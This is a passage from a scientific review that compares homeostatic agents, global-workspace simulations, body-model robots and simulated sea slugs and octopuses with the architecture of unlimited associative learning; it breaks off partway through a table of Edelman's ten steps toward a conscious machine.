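Homeostatic reinforcement learning adds the needs together and leaves the agent to learn which to serve first. In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022) have the needs compete directly. Their model has two groups of simulated neurons, one for each need. If x₁ and x₂ are the firing rates of the two groups, the first changes according to

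τ·dx₁/dt = −x₁ + f(a·x₁ + e₁ − Q·b·x₂ − (1 − Q)·c·f(x₁ + x₂)) + noise,

and the second follows the same equation with the numbers swapped. Here τ sets the speed of change, and e₁ is the gap between the actual and desired levels of the first need. The weight a makes a group excite itself, b makes it inhibit its rival, and c sets an inhibition that both groups share. Q sets the balance between the two kinds of inhibition, and f is an S-shaped curve that limits the firing rate. Because each group excites itself and suppresses the other, one usually wins, and the agent steers mainly towards whatever satisfies that need.

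Guerrero Rosado and colleagues ran three studies of 50 runs each in a simulated arena of 200 by 200 units. In the first, the agent needed security, which it found in a home corner, and arousal, which it found in the exposed centre. Security decayed quickly and arousal slowly. Like a rodent in an open arena, the agent kept returning home, stayed close to the walls and occasionally crossed the middle.

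In the second study, the agent needed water and warmth, and the warm area shrank during the run. The agent's average position while warming itself closely followed the edge of the warm area, with a correlation of 0.96. As the area shrank, the agent had to travel further and met its needs less well, but it did not start to neglect one need in favour of the other.

The winning group tended to stay active after the agent had satisfied its need, which delayed the switch to the other need. In the third study, the programmers briefly inhibited both groups at that point. The agent then kept both internal states closer to their desired levels and scored significantly higher on efficiency, fairness between needs and stability. A forager with such competition will probably need similar inhibition, or it may stay at the charger after its battery is full.

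The model's weights are fixed, and built-in gradients guide the agent to each resource, so the agent learns nothing. It can give water priority over warmth at a given moment, but it can't learn that a blue striped cylinder contains water. Guerrero Rosado and colleagues also chose arbitrary speeds for the changes in needs because they lacked physiological data.

Members of the same group have since extended the approach. In *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, Guerrero-Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2025) modelled a desert lizard that balances temperature, energy, hydration, security and mating. On the same three measures, it outperformed a control agent that could not sense its internal state. A "cautious" version put security ahead of the other needs. *Motivational Cognitive Maps for Self-Regulated Autonomous Navigation* adds learning. Its network combines vision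 with signals about internal needs to form a map of the surroundings, which a reinforcement-learning agent uses to forage. The map can therefore represent the same place differently when the agent's needs change.

Other agents learn directly from homeostatic rewards. Yoshida and colleagues review simulations in which agents take camera images as input and produce continuous movements, along with one system that worked on a real robot. In some simulations, agents developed coordinated whole-body movement because they had to move to find food. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes a forager that keeps several variables near their set points, built to test whether competing needs and a rich environment are enough to produce complex behaviour.

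In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents receive a reward proportional to how much their drive falls, and some can also sense a partner's internal state. An agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself, much as a robot with a low battery might move more slowly towards its charger. A neglected need can therefore become steadily harder to meet, which gives the agent a reason to act early. The proposal for a soft robot, discussed in a later section, goes further by making the machine's own persistence its ultimate value.

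Researchers can now also test such agents on a shared benchmark. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* reports on EVAAA, a three-dimensional survival benchmark presented in 2025, and on the wider framework behind it, published in August 2026. In that framework, signals from inside the agent regulate both its learning and its behaviour.

Bodily needs do not account for every kind of reward. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory has no set point for novelty or company, and a forager with all its needs met would have little reason to explore. This matters for UAL because a forager that never approaches unfamiliar objects can't learn about them. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) treats body-based rewards as a complement to curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for finding something new.

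It is also unclear whether the common currency has to be a single number. Yoshida and colleagues discuss work by Dulberg's group in which each need had its own learning sub-agent and the sub-agents competed to choose the next action, which was more efficient in complex environments. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026) proposes keeping separate totals for approach and avoidance. The difference between them sets the direction of behaviour, and the smaller of the two measures conflict. An agent with approach at 0.8 and avoidance at 0.7 has the same difference, 0.1, as an agent with approach at 0.1 and avoidance at 0, but the first has a conflict of 0.7 and the second has none. In Verschure's theory, the first agent needs more evidence before it commits itself. A forager that kept only the difference would approach water beside a predator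 as readily as a nearly worthless puddle with no predator nearby.

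## Sharing information and recognising self-caused signals

To revalue food immediately, a forager needs an association unit that can send predicted outcomes to the reinforcing unit. The association unit must also exchange signals with perception, action and memory, so that each can use the others' outputs. A related task is to distinguish changes that the forager causes from changes in the world. Modellers have mostly treated the two tasks separately, using a global workspace to exchange signals and a model of the body to identify self-caused changes.

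### The workspace model of 1998

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in the late 1980s, describes the brain as many specialised processors working in parallel. In Dehaene's (2026) lecture summary of the theory, only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the other processors.

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, turned part of the theory into a simulated network. Their workspace is a scattered population of neurons with long-range connections, not a single brain area. In the theory it exchanges signals with five kinds of processor, for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Signals coming down from the workspace control how strongly each processor neuron responds:

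activity = σ(A × F(D)).

A is the neuron's ordinary input, D is the input from the workspace, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. F equals 1 when D is zero, approaches 2 as D rises and approaches 0 as D becomes strongly negative. An ordinary input of 3 therefore counts as 3 when the workspace sends no input, as nearly 6 when the workspace amplifies it and as almost nothing when the workspace suppresses it.

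Dehaene and colleagues tested the network on the Stroop task, in which a person sees, say, the word "red" printed in green and has to answer "green". This is hard because people have far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours. The forager would face a similar problem if it had always used colour to find food and now had to use pattern.

After each answer the network receives a reward signal of +1 or −1, which strengthens or weakens the connections it has just used. An error also weakens the links among the active workspace neurons, so that their pattern tends to break up and another can replace it. In addition, an error raises vigilance, a signal that boosts the whole workspace. Vigilance rises halfway to 1 after an error and falls by a tenth of its current value after a success. If it starts at 0.2, one error takes it to 0.6, and the network needs 11 correct answers in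 a row to bring it back below 0.2.

When the simulation switched to the Stroop task without warning, the network made a series of errors and went through different workspace patterns for about 30 trials before settling on one that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. Runs with other starting connections always reached such a pattern, within about 5 to 50 trials. With further practice, the direct connections from colours to names grew strong enough to produce the answer alone, and the workspace became inactive. But if the network had to answer after the stimulus had gone, even plain colour naming needed the workspace, because its self-sustaining activity kept the colour represented.

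The delay result connects the workspace to trace conditioning, but other parts of the simulation are further from unlimited associative learning. The network learns from the reward itself rather than from a prediction error, so it has no mechanism for blocking. The Stroop task also requires the network to use one feature and ignore another, whereas learning about a compound stimulus requires using both. *Apophatic science*, a paper on what computational models can reveal about consciousness, describes this workspace more modestly as a forum where reward and vigilance signals can combine with input signals, so that the network learns the task without explicit rules.

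The minimal UAL architecture keeps four of the five kinds of processor and drops the one for attention. Zacks and Jablonka include vigilance among the functions that amplification and inhibition between local networks can perform. The 1998 simulation partly supports them. The theory has a separate processor for attention, but the simulated network doesn't. Instead, the workspace's own connections do the amplifying and suppressing. But the network does have a separate vigilance signal, so the simulation doesn't show that competition between networks is enough.

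Zacks and Jablonka also point out that workspace theory makes no particular claim about learning, while UAL theory holds that the architecture evolved because it made learning possible. A program that shares information could therefore be a good workspace model, but it would be a good model of the association unit only if the sharing helped it learn.

### A simulated robot that rehearses its actions

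In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) used a workspace to control a simulated robot in a world much like the forager's. The robot is a small two-wheeled Khepera with a 64-by-64-pixel camera. It stands among a green, a red and a blue cylinder and can see only one at a time. Its controller has almost 40,000 artificial neurons and over three million connections. Each neuron stores a table of input patterns and their outputs. For a new pattern, it produces the output of the closest stored pattern, or no output if none is close enough.

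A reactive circuit proposes actions directly from the camera image, but a veto blocks each action until its salience passes a threshold. Meanwhile, the workspace broadcasts the image to three association areas, which can each supply the view that would follow from a proposed action. These views compete to enter the workspace, which then broadcasts the winner, so the robot can look several actions ahead. Reward and punishment neurons respond to the imagined views and raise or lower the salience of the action under consideration.

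In one run, the robot saw the green cylinder, and the strongest proposal was to turn right. By the eighth cycle of the program, the workspace held the view the robot would get by turning right, the red cylinder. That activated the punishment neurons, and by cycle 13 turning left had become the strongest proposal. The controller went back to the green image and rehearsed the left turn, which produced an image of the blue cylinder and activated the reward neurons. At cycle 23 the robot turned left, about 17 seconds after first seeing the green cylinder.

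The UAL diagrams don't specify how long the units should exchange signals before the forager acts, and the veto offers one answer. The rehearsal also provides the link between an action and the view that follows it, which quick revaluation needs, because the controller stores that view separately from its value. If a programmer changed only the value of blue, the robot should reject the left turn the next time it rehearsed it.

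Shanahan didn't run that test, and the robot learned none of this from experience. Before each run, a training script installed the proposed actions, the expected views and their values. Shanahan calls learning with less supervision an obvious next step. The rehearsal also leaves large parts of the space of possible plans unexplored and can backtrack only crudely.

### Removing the workspace and the self-model

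A working model makes it possible to remove one part and see what fails. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with four small agents that move around a grid and see an area of seven by seven squares:

- The reactive agent has no memory.
- The recurrent agent has a network of 64 units with feedback.
- The workspace agent adds four slots of 16 numbers each. It writes to the first empty slot, overwrites a fixed one if all are full, and reads every slot when it chooses an action.
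- The self-model agent adds a network that doesn't see the world directly. It receives 89 numbers describing the workspace, the recurrent network and the agent's intended action, and condenses them into a summary.

All four agents learned by imitating a program that had the right answers, not from reward. For the main experiments, Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points.

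In the test of the workspace, an agent saw two cues, a colour and a type of object. It then moved through an empty room and reported the colour at one signal and the object at a later one. Phua reduced or removed the workspace after training.

| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | No workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports correct | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Broadcast index | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0 by definition |
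| Sharpness of the jump in workspace activity | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |

Performance collapsed without a workspace because Phua had blocked every other route by which the cues could reach the agent's decisions. The reactive and recurrent agents, which had no workspace, never received the cues. They chose the right action on 16% and 15% of steps, compared with 91% for the workspace agent and 14% for a random choice among seven actions. In a smaller control experiment, a recurrent agent with a self-model but no workspace could see the cues directly and reached about 80% accuracy on its reports, so the task can be done fairly well without a workspace.

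The fall to 28% with two slots is more informative, because two slots could have held both cues. The fall probably happened both because later inputs pushed cues out of the smaller workspace and because the agent had learned to read four slots.

The broadcast index is harder to interpret. It measures how evenly each slot resembles the others. If all K slots are equally similar, its formula reduces to 1 − 1/(K − 1), which gives 0.67 for four slots and 0 for two, almost exactly the values Phua measured. The drop may therefore reflect only the number of slots, not a change in how widely information travels.

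To test the self-model, Phua had the agent classify a noisy cue and state its confidence. The confidence score was the probability that the agent would be more confident on a correct trial than on an incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is uninformative. With the self-model, the agent classified 88.5% of cues correctly and had a confidence score of 0.92. Without it, accuracy was almost the same, at 88.2%, but the confidence score was exactly 0.50. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people respond accurately to things they report not seeing.

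Here too, the wiring explains much of the result. The confidence output read only from the self-model, so removing the self-model left it stuck at about 0.54 on every trial, and a constant can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The effect of removing only the workspace was harder to predict. The agent's confidence score fell to 0.49, though the agent could have become confident about everything because nothing contradicted it. Classification stayed accurate, which fits the UAL authors' view that a learner needs no higher-order monitor, but only loosely, because these agents had finished learning before they lost theirs.

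Phua then added random noise to the workspace and measured how much it took to lower report accuracy to 75%. For the workspace agent, noise of about 4% of the signal's size was enough, and at 10% the agent was close to guessing. Training it with noise did not help. The self-model agent still got over 80% right with noise of 50%, though in a follow-up with five copies, two fell to 75% accuracy with noise of about 17%. The self-model agent still tolerated noise with its self-model switched off, so the self-model can't have been filtering out the noise as the agent ran. The difference may come from training, since this agent also had to learn to predict its own errors.

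A hub that shares all the information it receives also spreads any errors in it. This gives some support to the UAL design, in which each unit suppresses weak or competing signals before they reach the centre, but Phua did not test that kind of inhibition.

Phua's last result uses a measure that researchers often read as a sign of consciousness. They send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain and record the electrical response, which is complex and hard to compress when the person is awake and simpler in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua instead sends a pulse of noise into the agent, converts the activity that follows into ones and zeros, and measures how far a program can compress them. The workspace agent scored 0.33, the recurrent agent 0.78 and the reactive agent 0.84, so the measure would rank the reactive agent highest, although it has no memory, if the scores were read as they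 are in patients.

Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes the rest of the network follow a common signal, so its activity becomes repetitive and easy to compress. Agents that fail at the task may also behave erratically, which raises their scores. The low score is therefore poor evidence about whether the workspace integrates information, as a high score would have been. Phua does not take the result to refute the measure in brains, and states that none of the agents is conscious.

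Phua's workspace also does much less than an association unit. It passes its contents to the part of the agent that chooses actions, and in one agent to the self-model, but it has no reinforcement unit to exchange signals with. Inputs don't compete to enter it. Because the agents learned by imitation, the experiments don't test whether a hub helps an agent learn from reward. A closer test would train two foragers on reward, both with direct links between their units but only one with a hub, and compare what they could learn.

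### Subtracting the effects of one's own movement

To separate self-caused from world-caused changes, the forager can predict the effect of its own movement and subtract it from what it senses:

e = s − f(b, m).

Here s is the change in sensory input, m is the efference copy of the motor command, and b is the forager's current estimate of its posture and position. The function f, called a forward model, predicts how the input would change if nothing but the forager moved. The remainder, e, is the change in input that the forager's own movement does not explain.

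Suppose a cylinder 100 centimetres away appears 20 pixels wide in the forager's camera image. After the forager drives 10 centimetres towards it, the cylinder should appear 22.2 pixels wide. If it appears 25 pixels wide, the forager's own movement caused 2.2 of the 5 extra pixels. The other 2.8 are what the forager would see if the cylinder had also rolled 10 centimetres towards it.

The subtraction is only as reliable as the prediction. If the wheels slip and the forager covers just 5 centimetres, the image widens to 21.1 pixels and the remainder is −1.1. A cylinder rolling 5 centimetres away would have produced the same remainder. To tell the two apart, the forager needs more evidence, such as whether the pillars behind the cylinder also look further away than they should.

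A forward model can learn from its own errors by the same rule the forager uses to learn the value of food. If worn tyres reduce the distance the forager moves on the command "drive 10 centimetres" to 8 centimetres, the model's prediction gradually falls towards 8. Cylinders that roll by themselves may cause the forager to misjudge how far it has moved on a particular drive. With a lower learning rate, these errors average out, provided that the cylinders' movements aren't correlated with the forager's commands.

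Human brains seem to make similar predictions, which is one reason people's own touch tickles them less than someone else's. The predictions depend on what a person takes to be part of their body. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, and the rubber hand begins to feel like the person's own. Aymerich-Franch, Petit and colleagues (2016) found in *Forward modelling the rubber hand* that if someone then brushed only the rubber hand, the real hand felt numb. They concluded that the illusion changes the brain's predictions about the sensory effects of movement.

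### Why learned actions need a model of the body

The simple inhibitory signal of nematodes and sea slugs works because each reflex movement has roughly the same sensory effect every time, so evolution can set the signal's strength. The main drawback is that the animal may also miss an external touch while it is moving.

This solution fails when the effect of a command depends on earlier movements. If the forager had an arm of two 10-centimetre segments, stretched straight ahead, bending the elbow 90 degrees to the left would move the hand 10 centimetres back and 10 to the left. If the forager had first swung the whole arm 90 degrees to the left, the same elbow command would move the hand 10 centimetres back and 10 to the right. A fixed signal that cancelled the command's effect in the first case would be wrong in the second.

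A body model lets the forager predict the effects of movement sequences it has never tried. The model predicts the posture after the first movement, uses that posture to predict the effect of the next, and so on, so ten rules, one for each elementary movement, cover every sequence. Storing a separate prediction for each sequence would require 1,000 predictions for sequences of three movements and 100,000 for sequences of five. The forager also couldn't inherit a prediction for a sequence that no ancestor had performed, or learn one before trying the sequence itself.

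This argument shows that the forager needs a model whose predictions can be chained, but it doesn't show that the forager must learn the model from scratch. A robot's designer knows the length of each arm segment and can supply the geometry. Learning becomes necessary when the body changes, such as when an animal grows or a robot's tyres wear down.

In the view of Birch and colleagues, UAL requires an animal to register whether it caused a stimulus and to process self-caused stimuli differently from others. An animal that lives by smell and touch could also do this, so the model need not be a detailed map of space. Some critics argued that the UAL framework had neglected spatial perception and proposed three-dimensional representation as a further requirement. Birch and colleagues reply that this proposal relies too heavily on vision.

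### A robot and its rotated hand

In *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023) had an iCub humanoid robot learn a model of its own body. The robot first watched its hand while making random movements, without anyone labelling the results. Its network of simulated neurons learned how the direction of movement it sensed from within corresponded to the direction it saw.

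For the test, Zhao and colleagues hid the robot's hand behind a tablet computer that filmed it and displayed the image at an angle. The robot then pointed at a target, and its pointing error showed where it located its hand. The robot's estimate shifted by 12 degrees when the image was off by 12, and by 24 degrees when the image was off by 30. At 45 degrees the estimate did not shift, so the robot was ignoring the image and relying on its internal sense of position. People and macaques show a similar pattern, in which the shift grows at small angles and then levels off or shrinks.

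Further tests in simulation come closer to separating self from world. When the robot moved its hand without seeing one, the network's output area responded as if the moving hand was its own. When the robot kept still and saw a hand move, the area did not respond. A delay of 100 milliseconds between the movement and the image weakened the illusion, and a delay of 500 milliseconds eliminated it.

Zhao and colleagues also disabled the two areas where the network combines vision with the sense of position. Disabling the lower area removed the illusion, while disabling the higher one led the robot to follow the image at most angles, including large ones. So in this model, combining the senses and rejecting a false match depend on different parts of the network.

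The robot's behaviour suggests that, when a wheel slip leaves an ambiguous remainder, the forager could treat a small mismatch as an error in its estimate of its own body and correct the estimate, and attribute a large one to the world. Researchers disagree about how sharp this switch should be. *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (2018) reports an earlier robot version of the illusion that used touch as well as vision. It explains the shift as a blend of errors from all the senses, not as a choice between "my hand" and "not my hand". The drop to zero at 45 degrees in the later robot looks more like a choice, so a model may need to blend small mismatches and reject large ones.

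The iCub model compares two estimates of where the hand is. It doesn't subtract predicted input from what the robot sees, and each trial involves one simple movement, so it hasn't been tested on chained actions. It also doesn't learn from reward. In *Meet the authors*, an interview about the project, Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023) describe a separate model from their group that reproduces 15 classical-conditioning experiments. They say they want to build a fuller robot self-model on this earlier work. A robot that ran both models together could begin to learn which of its own movements bring food and which objects just happen to be there when food arrives.

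## Complete agents and robots compared with the architecture

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a program or robot as an implementation of unlimited associative learning (UAL) as a whole. Several groups have built complete agents that sense, choose, move and learn in one continuous loop. They built them for other purposes, such as explaining how a sea slug chooses its prey or how a hippocampus supports navigation, so their experiments only partly match the five features of UAL.

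The most useful case for the theory is a simulated sea slug that its makers later turned into an octopus-like agent by adding a memory. In UAL theory, the sea slug *Aplysia* falls below the threshold and octopuses fall above it, so the two versions show what one group of modellers thought an animal would need to cross it.

### A simulated sea slug

*Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* (Brown, Caetano-Anollés and colleagues, 2018) describes Cyberslug, a simulated slug that copies the decision circuit of *Pleurobranchaea californica*, a predatory sea slug whose neurons physiologists have studied individually. Cyberslug wanders among two kinds of prey named after real sea slugs, the harmless "Hermi" and the noxious "Flab". Both give off betaine, an amino acid that signals food, and each also has its own odour.

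The slug learns about the two odours by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a maximum value of 1. The value of Hermi's odour therefore rises just as the forager's expectation did over its first meals. The slug then works out how attractive its surroundings are:

incentive = B/(1 + k₁V_H·H) + k₃V_H·H − k₃V_F·F.

B, H and F are the strengths of betaine and the two prey odours, V_H and V_F are the learned values, and k₁ and k₃ are constants. If both constants and all the odour strengths are set to 1 for illustration, a slug with no experience gives both prey an incentive of 1, because it responds only to the betaine. After full training, the incentive is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for Hermi and 1 − 1 = 0 for Flab.

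The program then accounts for hunger by calculating an appetitive state, which rises with incentive and falls with satiation. The slug turns towards an odour when this value is above 0.245 and away when it is below. In one published run, the value was 0.545 as the slug steered towards prey and 0.029 later, when it was avoiding them. Nutrition starts at 0.8, rises by 0.3 with each prey eaten and otherwise shrinks by 0.05% per step, so it halves in about 1,390 steps without food. Like real *Pleurobranchaea*, a starving simulated slug eats Flab despite what it has learned, and a very full one turns away even from Hermi.

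Some of this resembles the UAL architecture. Sensation, memory and bodily need converge on one decision, and when the slug is close to one prey, the odour of the other has less influence on its steering. The signals therefore compete without a separate attention unit, as Birch and colleagues propose. But the appetitive state is only a number that determines which way the slug turns and whose value drops briefly during an avoidance turn. It provides the rest of the program with no information about which prey the slug is approaching or what should follow.

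The learning is limited as the UAL framework defines the term. The equation adds up the learned values of separate odours. It has one interaction, which is built in: a learned Hermi odour reduces the weight of betaine. Hermi's odour can only attract and Flab's can only repel, so the slug could learn that Flab was no longer bad but not that it had become good. The slug also never meets a strictly neutral stimulus, because it turns away from any odour by default, and learning reverses the direction of that turn.

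An optional third prey, "Faux-Flab", shows the limitation. It smells like Flab but is as rewarding as Hermi. If the slug ate Flab and Faux-Flab alternately, and each Faux-Flab counted as an absence of punishment, its aversion would swing between one third and two thirds indefinitely. An animal that could combine the odour with a difference in colour would soon tell them apart.

### A drug and its aftermath

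In *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision*, Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette (2020) extended the simulated slug into an agent called ASIMOV. They added pain and a small circuit for experiencing reward, in which one simulated neuron amplifies reward signals and passes them to a second. The connection between the two weakens with heavy use, so frequent large rewards have less and less effect. When the rewards stop, the circuit's output becomes negative, which the modellers treat as withdrawal.

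Gribkova and colleagues then offered the agent a drug with its own odour, a very large reward and no nutritional value. The environment began with three Hermis and three Flabs, and they later added six doses of the drug. The agent usually found its first dose by accident while pursuing prey, then ate the drug more and more often and got less from it each time. Its preference for the drug depended little on how full it was, though at very high levels of both satiation and reward it avoided everything. After removing the drug for a while, they brought it back with the same odour but no reward. On average over ten runs, the agent quickly went back to eating it, even after recovering from withdrawal, and ate much less only later.

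This is almost a test of revaluation, but the agent could learn that the drug had lost its reward only by eating some, so its return to the drug doesn't show that it can't revalue. A proper test would change the drug's value in a separate setting, for example by making the agent ill after a dose without the usual odour, and then present the odour. The agent would presumably fail, because it stores one value for the odour and no separate expectation of what the odour leads to.

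A full stomach changes ASIMOV's choices at once, without new learning. However, the agent has only one satiation variable for all foods, so filling up on Hermi would also reduce its interest in every other food. Rats that have eaten their fill of one food will still work for another, and experimenters rely on this to show that an animal expects a particular outcome.

### Adding a memory for sequences

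ASIMOV could learn from experience but kept no record of it. Ekaterina Gribkova therefore added the Feature Association Matrix (FAM), a memory module modeled on the hippocampus and informed by studies of octopus brains. Gribkova, Girish Chowdhary and Rhanor Gillette published the combined agent in 2024. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *From ‘CyberSlug’ to ‘CyberOctopus’* presents it as a "CyberOctopus".

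The matrix stores associations between pairs of stimuli. According to the University of Illinois' *ASIMOV*, the project's page, each association has a strength, an order and an expected reward. Suppose the forager has this memory and passes a red lamp, then a pillar, then the blue striped cylinder, where it finds food. The algorithm works as follows:

1. On reaching the pillar, the forager strengthens the link between lamp and pillar and records that the lamp came first.
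2. On reaching the cylinder, it does the same for pillar and cylinder. The two links share the pillar, so together they form a chain from lamp to cylinder.
3. When it finds food, it assigns reward along the chain it has already established, which gives the whole sequence a value.
4. On later trips it compares the rewards of different paths and strengthens or weakens their links accordingly.

The third step differs from temporal-difference learning, which moves value back only one link per run. The forager learns the sequence first, and a single meal can then give value to all of it. This requires the forager to store links that may never lead to food, but there are not many of them, since 20 stimuli form 190 pairs and 100 stimuli form 4,950.

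The program turns a chain into a map by adding a distance and a direction to each link. If the pillar is 3 metres east of the lamp and the cylinder is 4 metres north of the pillar, adding the two steps puts the cylinder 5 metres from the lamp, at about 53 degrees north of east. The forager can then drive 5 metres instead of 7, along a line it has never taken. It could do this even if it had learned the two links on different days and never made the whole trip.

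The simulated agent operated in an environment of landmarks, only some of which carried rewards. It sought out novelty as well as reward, learned where the obstacles were and found shortcuts. The drive towards novelty fills a gap left by purely homeostatic rewards.

Pairwise links are ambiguous when two routes share a landmark. If one route runs from a lamp to a pillar to a cylinder, and another runs from a bell to the same pillar to an empty box, the pillar is linked to both the cylinder and the box. An agent at the pillar would have to remember what came before it to know what comes next, and a link between two items doesn't contain that information. The project's description specifies unique, non-overlapping landmarks, which avoids the problem.

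The step from slug to octopus therefore added some of what UAL requires. One mechanism produced chains, maps and values that spread to earlier stimuli, which supports Birch and colleagues' expectation that several of the five features arise together. Adding a hippocampus-like module is also reasonable under the theory, because Zacks and Jablonka argue that the hippocampus of early vertebrates was both a memory and an association unit. But the matrix takes each landmark as a ready-made item, rather than building a blue striped cylinder from blue and stripes. There is also the same question about revaluation for its stored rewards as for the slug's odour values.

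Gribkova and Gillette chose each addition themselves to follow a plausible evolutionary course; the simulation did not evolve them. It shows that a valuation circuit like the slug's can remain in place while a new memory uses it, which is part of what UAL's proponents wanted from a model of how such systems arose. The group's larger aim, stated on its website, Entience, is "a realistic machine consciousness" built by expanding simple circuits taken from nature.

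### An octopus that remembers what, when and where

Memory has proved difficult to test in real octopuses. Cuttlefish can learn that their preferred food, shrimp, will be available at one place after a long delay, and that they can get only crab after a short one. When Poncet and colleagues ran a similar experiment on seven octopuses, six used simpler rules, such as alternating between the two pots or returning to whichever had just provided food. Krichmar (2026), in *Simulating Episodic Like Memory in Octopus*, asked whether the task had been too easy for memory to be worthwhile.

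The simulated octopus has a table that stores a value for every combination of item, hour and place. The simulation uses a model that Kandimalla (2025) had applied to cuttlefish. In the basic version, two foods, three hours and a grid of 64 squares give 384 entries. If the octopus finds shrimp worth 4 points in the third hour, the entry for shrimp at that hour and place moves a tenth of the way towards 4. The probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value. With fully learned values of 4 for shrimp and 1 for crab, and a fixed value of 0.5 for roaming, the octopus would choose shrimp in the third hour about 93% of the time.

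This is a real test of combinations. Suppose a simpler learner added a value for the item to a value for the hour. To choose shrimp in the third hour it would need

shrimp + hour 3 > crab + hour 3,

so shrimp must be worth more than crab. To choose crab in the first hour it would need crab to be worth more than shrimp. No set of values can do both, so only a learner that stores the item and the hour together can switch in this way. In 100 runs, the octopus with the table tended to choose crab after one hour and shrimp after three, and none of the simple rules did.

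The simple rules still earned a lot of points. If half the trials came after one hour and half after three, perfect choices would earn an average of 2.5 points, and an octopus that always took the crab would earn 1. If crab were worth 2 points, the averages would be 3 and 2, so the gap would be smaller. Krichmar's simulations show the same narrowing. Nobody knows how much more the real animals liked one food than the other.

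Krichmar then introduced a predator that was present for only part of the day. The octopus lost 8 points if the predator caught it. In this version, with a larger grid and a six-hour day, only the octopus with the table finished with a clear gain. The one that always chose crab ended up near zero, because the crabs happened to live away from the predator, and the other rules lost points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the octopus with the table could also hide, which made it invisible to the predator, whereas the simple rules as published choose only between crab and shrimp. Some of the advantage may come from being able to hide rather than from remembering when to hide.

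The result is still relevant to interpreting negative findings. An animal can have a capacity and not use it when a simpler rule works, which is a practical reason to treat UAL as a marker but conclude nothing from its absence. Similarly, an artificial agent with an elaborate architecture may use only a small part of it to pass an easy task.

Krichmar's octopus falls well short of UAL in other ways. The programmer lists the items, hours and places in advance, and the program supplies the time of day, so the octopus never has to hold a stimulus in memory until food comes. If objects had ten features, each with ten possible versions, the table would need ten billion rows for objects alone. The values in the table also change slowly. If shrimp became worthless, the octopus would have to visit the same place at the same hour 14 times before the value of shrimp there fell below that of crab.

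### The Darwin robots

Krichmar had earlier worked on the Darwin series of robots at the Neurosciences Institute, under its director, Gerald Edelman. The group called its robots brain-based devices because a simulated nervous system, with areas and connections like those of an animal, controlled each robot's behaviour.

Bronfman and colleagues took their definition of value from this work, and the robots give it a concrete form. In *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, Krichmar (2021) describes a value system as a group of units that respond briefly to something important and send their output to many parts of the network at once, where it promotes changes in the connections. A simple rule of this kind is

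Δw = η × value signal × activity of the sending neuron × activity of the receiving neuron.

If the value signal is zero, the connection stays as it is, however often the two neurons fire together. A robot therefore learns mainly from coincidences that occur near something of value to it. Every Darwin robot in the brain-based series had a value system, which it used to link predicted value with observed value. This role is broader than the one in the 2016 diagram, where the error goes to particular links between the sensory and motor units.

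The robots addressed different parts of the problem. *Neurorobotics*, an overview of the field, shows Darwin IV in a conditioning task and reports that Darwin V could learn preferences and predict the value of objects. In 2004, Anil Seth, Jeffrey McKinstry, Edelman and Krichmar described another robot, which addressed visual binding. Its visual areas exchanged signals, and the neurons that responded to features of the same object came to fire in synchrony. For example, the neurons for blue and for stripes fired together when both features belonged to one cylinder, but at different times when they belonged to different objects.

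A unit that detects "blue and stripes" could also respond to a blue box next to a striped one. Synchrony solves this problem, which configural cues and Kenyon cells leave unsolved. To solve negative patterning, the robot would still need a unit that responds to the pair.

Later robots with a simulated hippocampus solved a spatial memory task and ran mazes. Some of the activity in the hippocampus depended on where the robot had come from or was about to go. A chain of pairwise links lacks this information when two routes share a landmark. Krichmar nevertheless calls these models brittle. They could not transfer what they had learned to another task or generalise from it, which counts against them under the 2025 definition of UAL because it includes transfer.

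In *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience*, McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues (2016) tested whether Darwin XIII, a humanoid robot 50 centimetres high, could hold an image in memory. They showed it an object for one second, waited a second, then showed it either the same object, possibly rotated, or a different one. If the objects matched, the robot had two seconds to make a particular arm movement. It had learned sequences of views from experience, so it could move in imagination from one orientation to another through the views in between. Shanahan's controller also ran through imagined views, but a script had installed them. Darwin XIII had to remember the first image across the delay, but it used that memory to compare two images, not to learn what predicts a reward.

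### Edelman's ten steps

Edelman had long doubted that building a conscious machine was possible or worthwhile. At a meeting in 2006, Krichmar reported on a conference about machine consciousness, and Edelman replied that the time had come to build a conscious machine. He then listed ten steps. Krichmar wrote them down and published them 15 years later, warning that the interpretation rests on his own notes and memory.

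| Step | What Edelman had in mind, as Krichmar recalls it | Nearest counterpart in UAL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reentrant architecture | Two-way links between groups of neurons, which experience strengthens or weakens | Two-way links between units |
| 2. Thalamo-cortical system | Signals circulating between the thalamus and the cortex | Association unit, loosely |
| 3. Value systems | Signals for hunger, fear and reward | Reinforcement unit |
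| 4. Phenotype | A compliant body that senses its own position | Embodiment |
| 5. Motor control | Choice and sequencing of actions, with efference copies | Motor unit and self/other registration |
| 6. Generalisation in learning and memory | Use of what the machine has learned in new situations | Transfer, in the 2025 definition |
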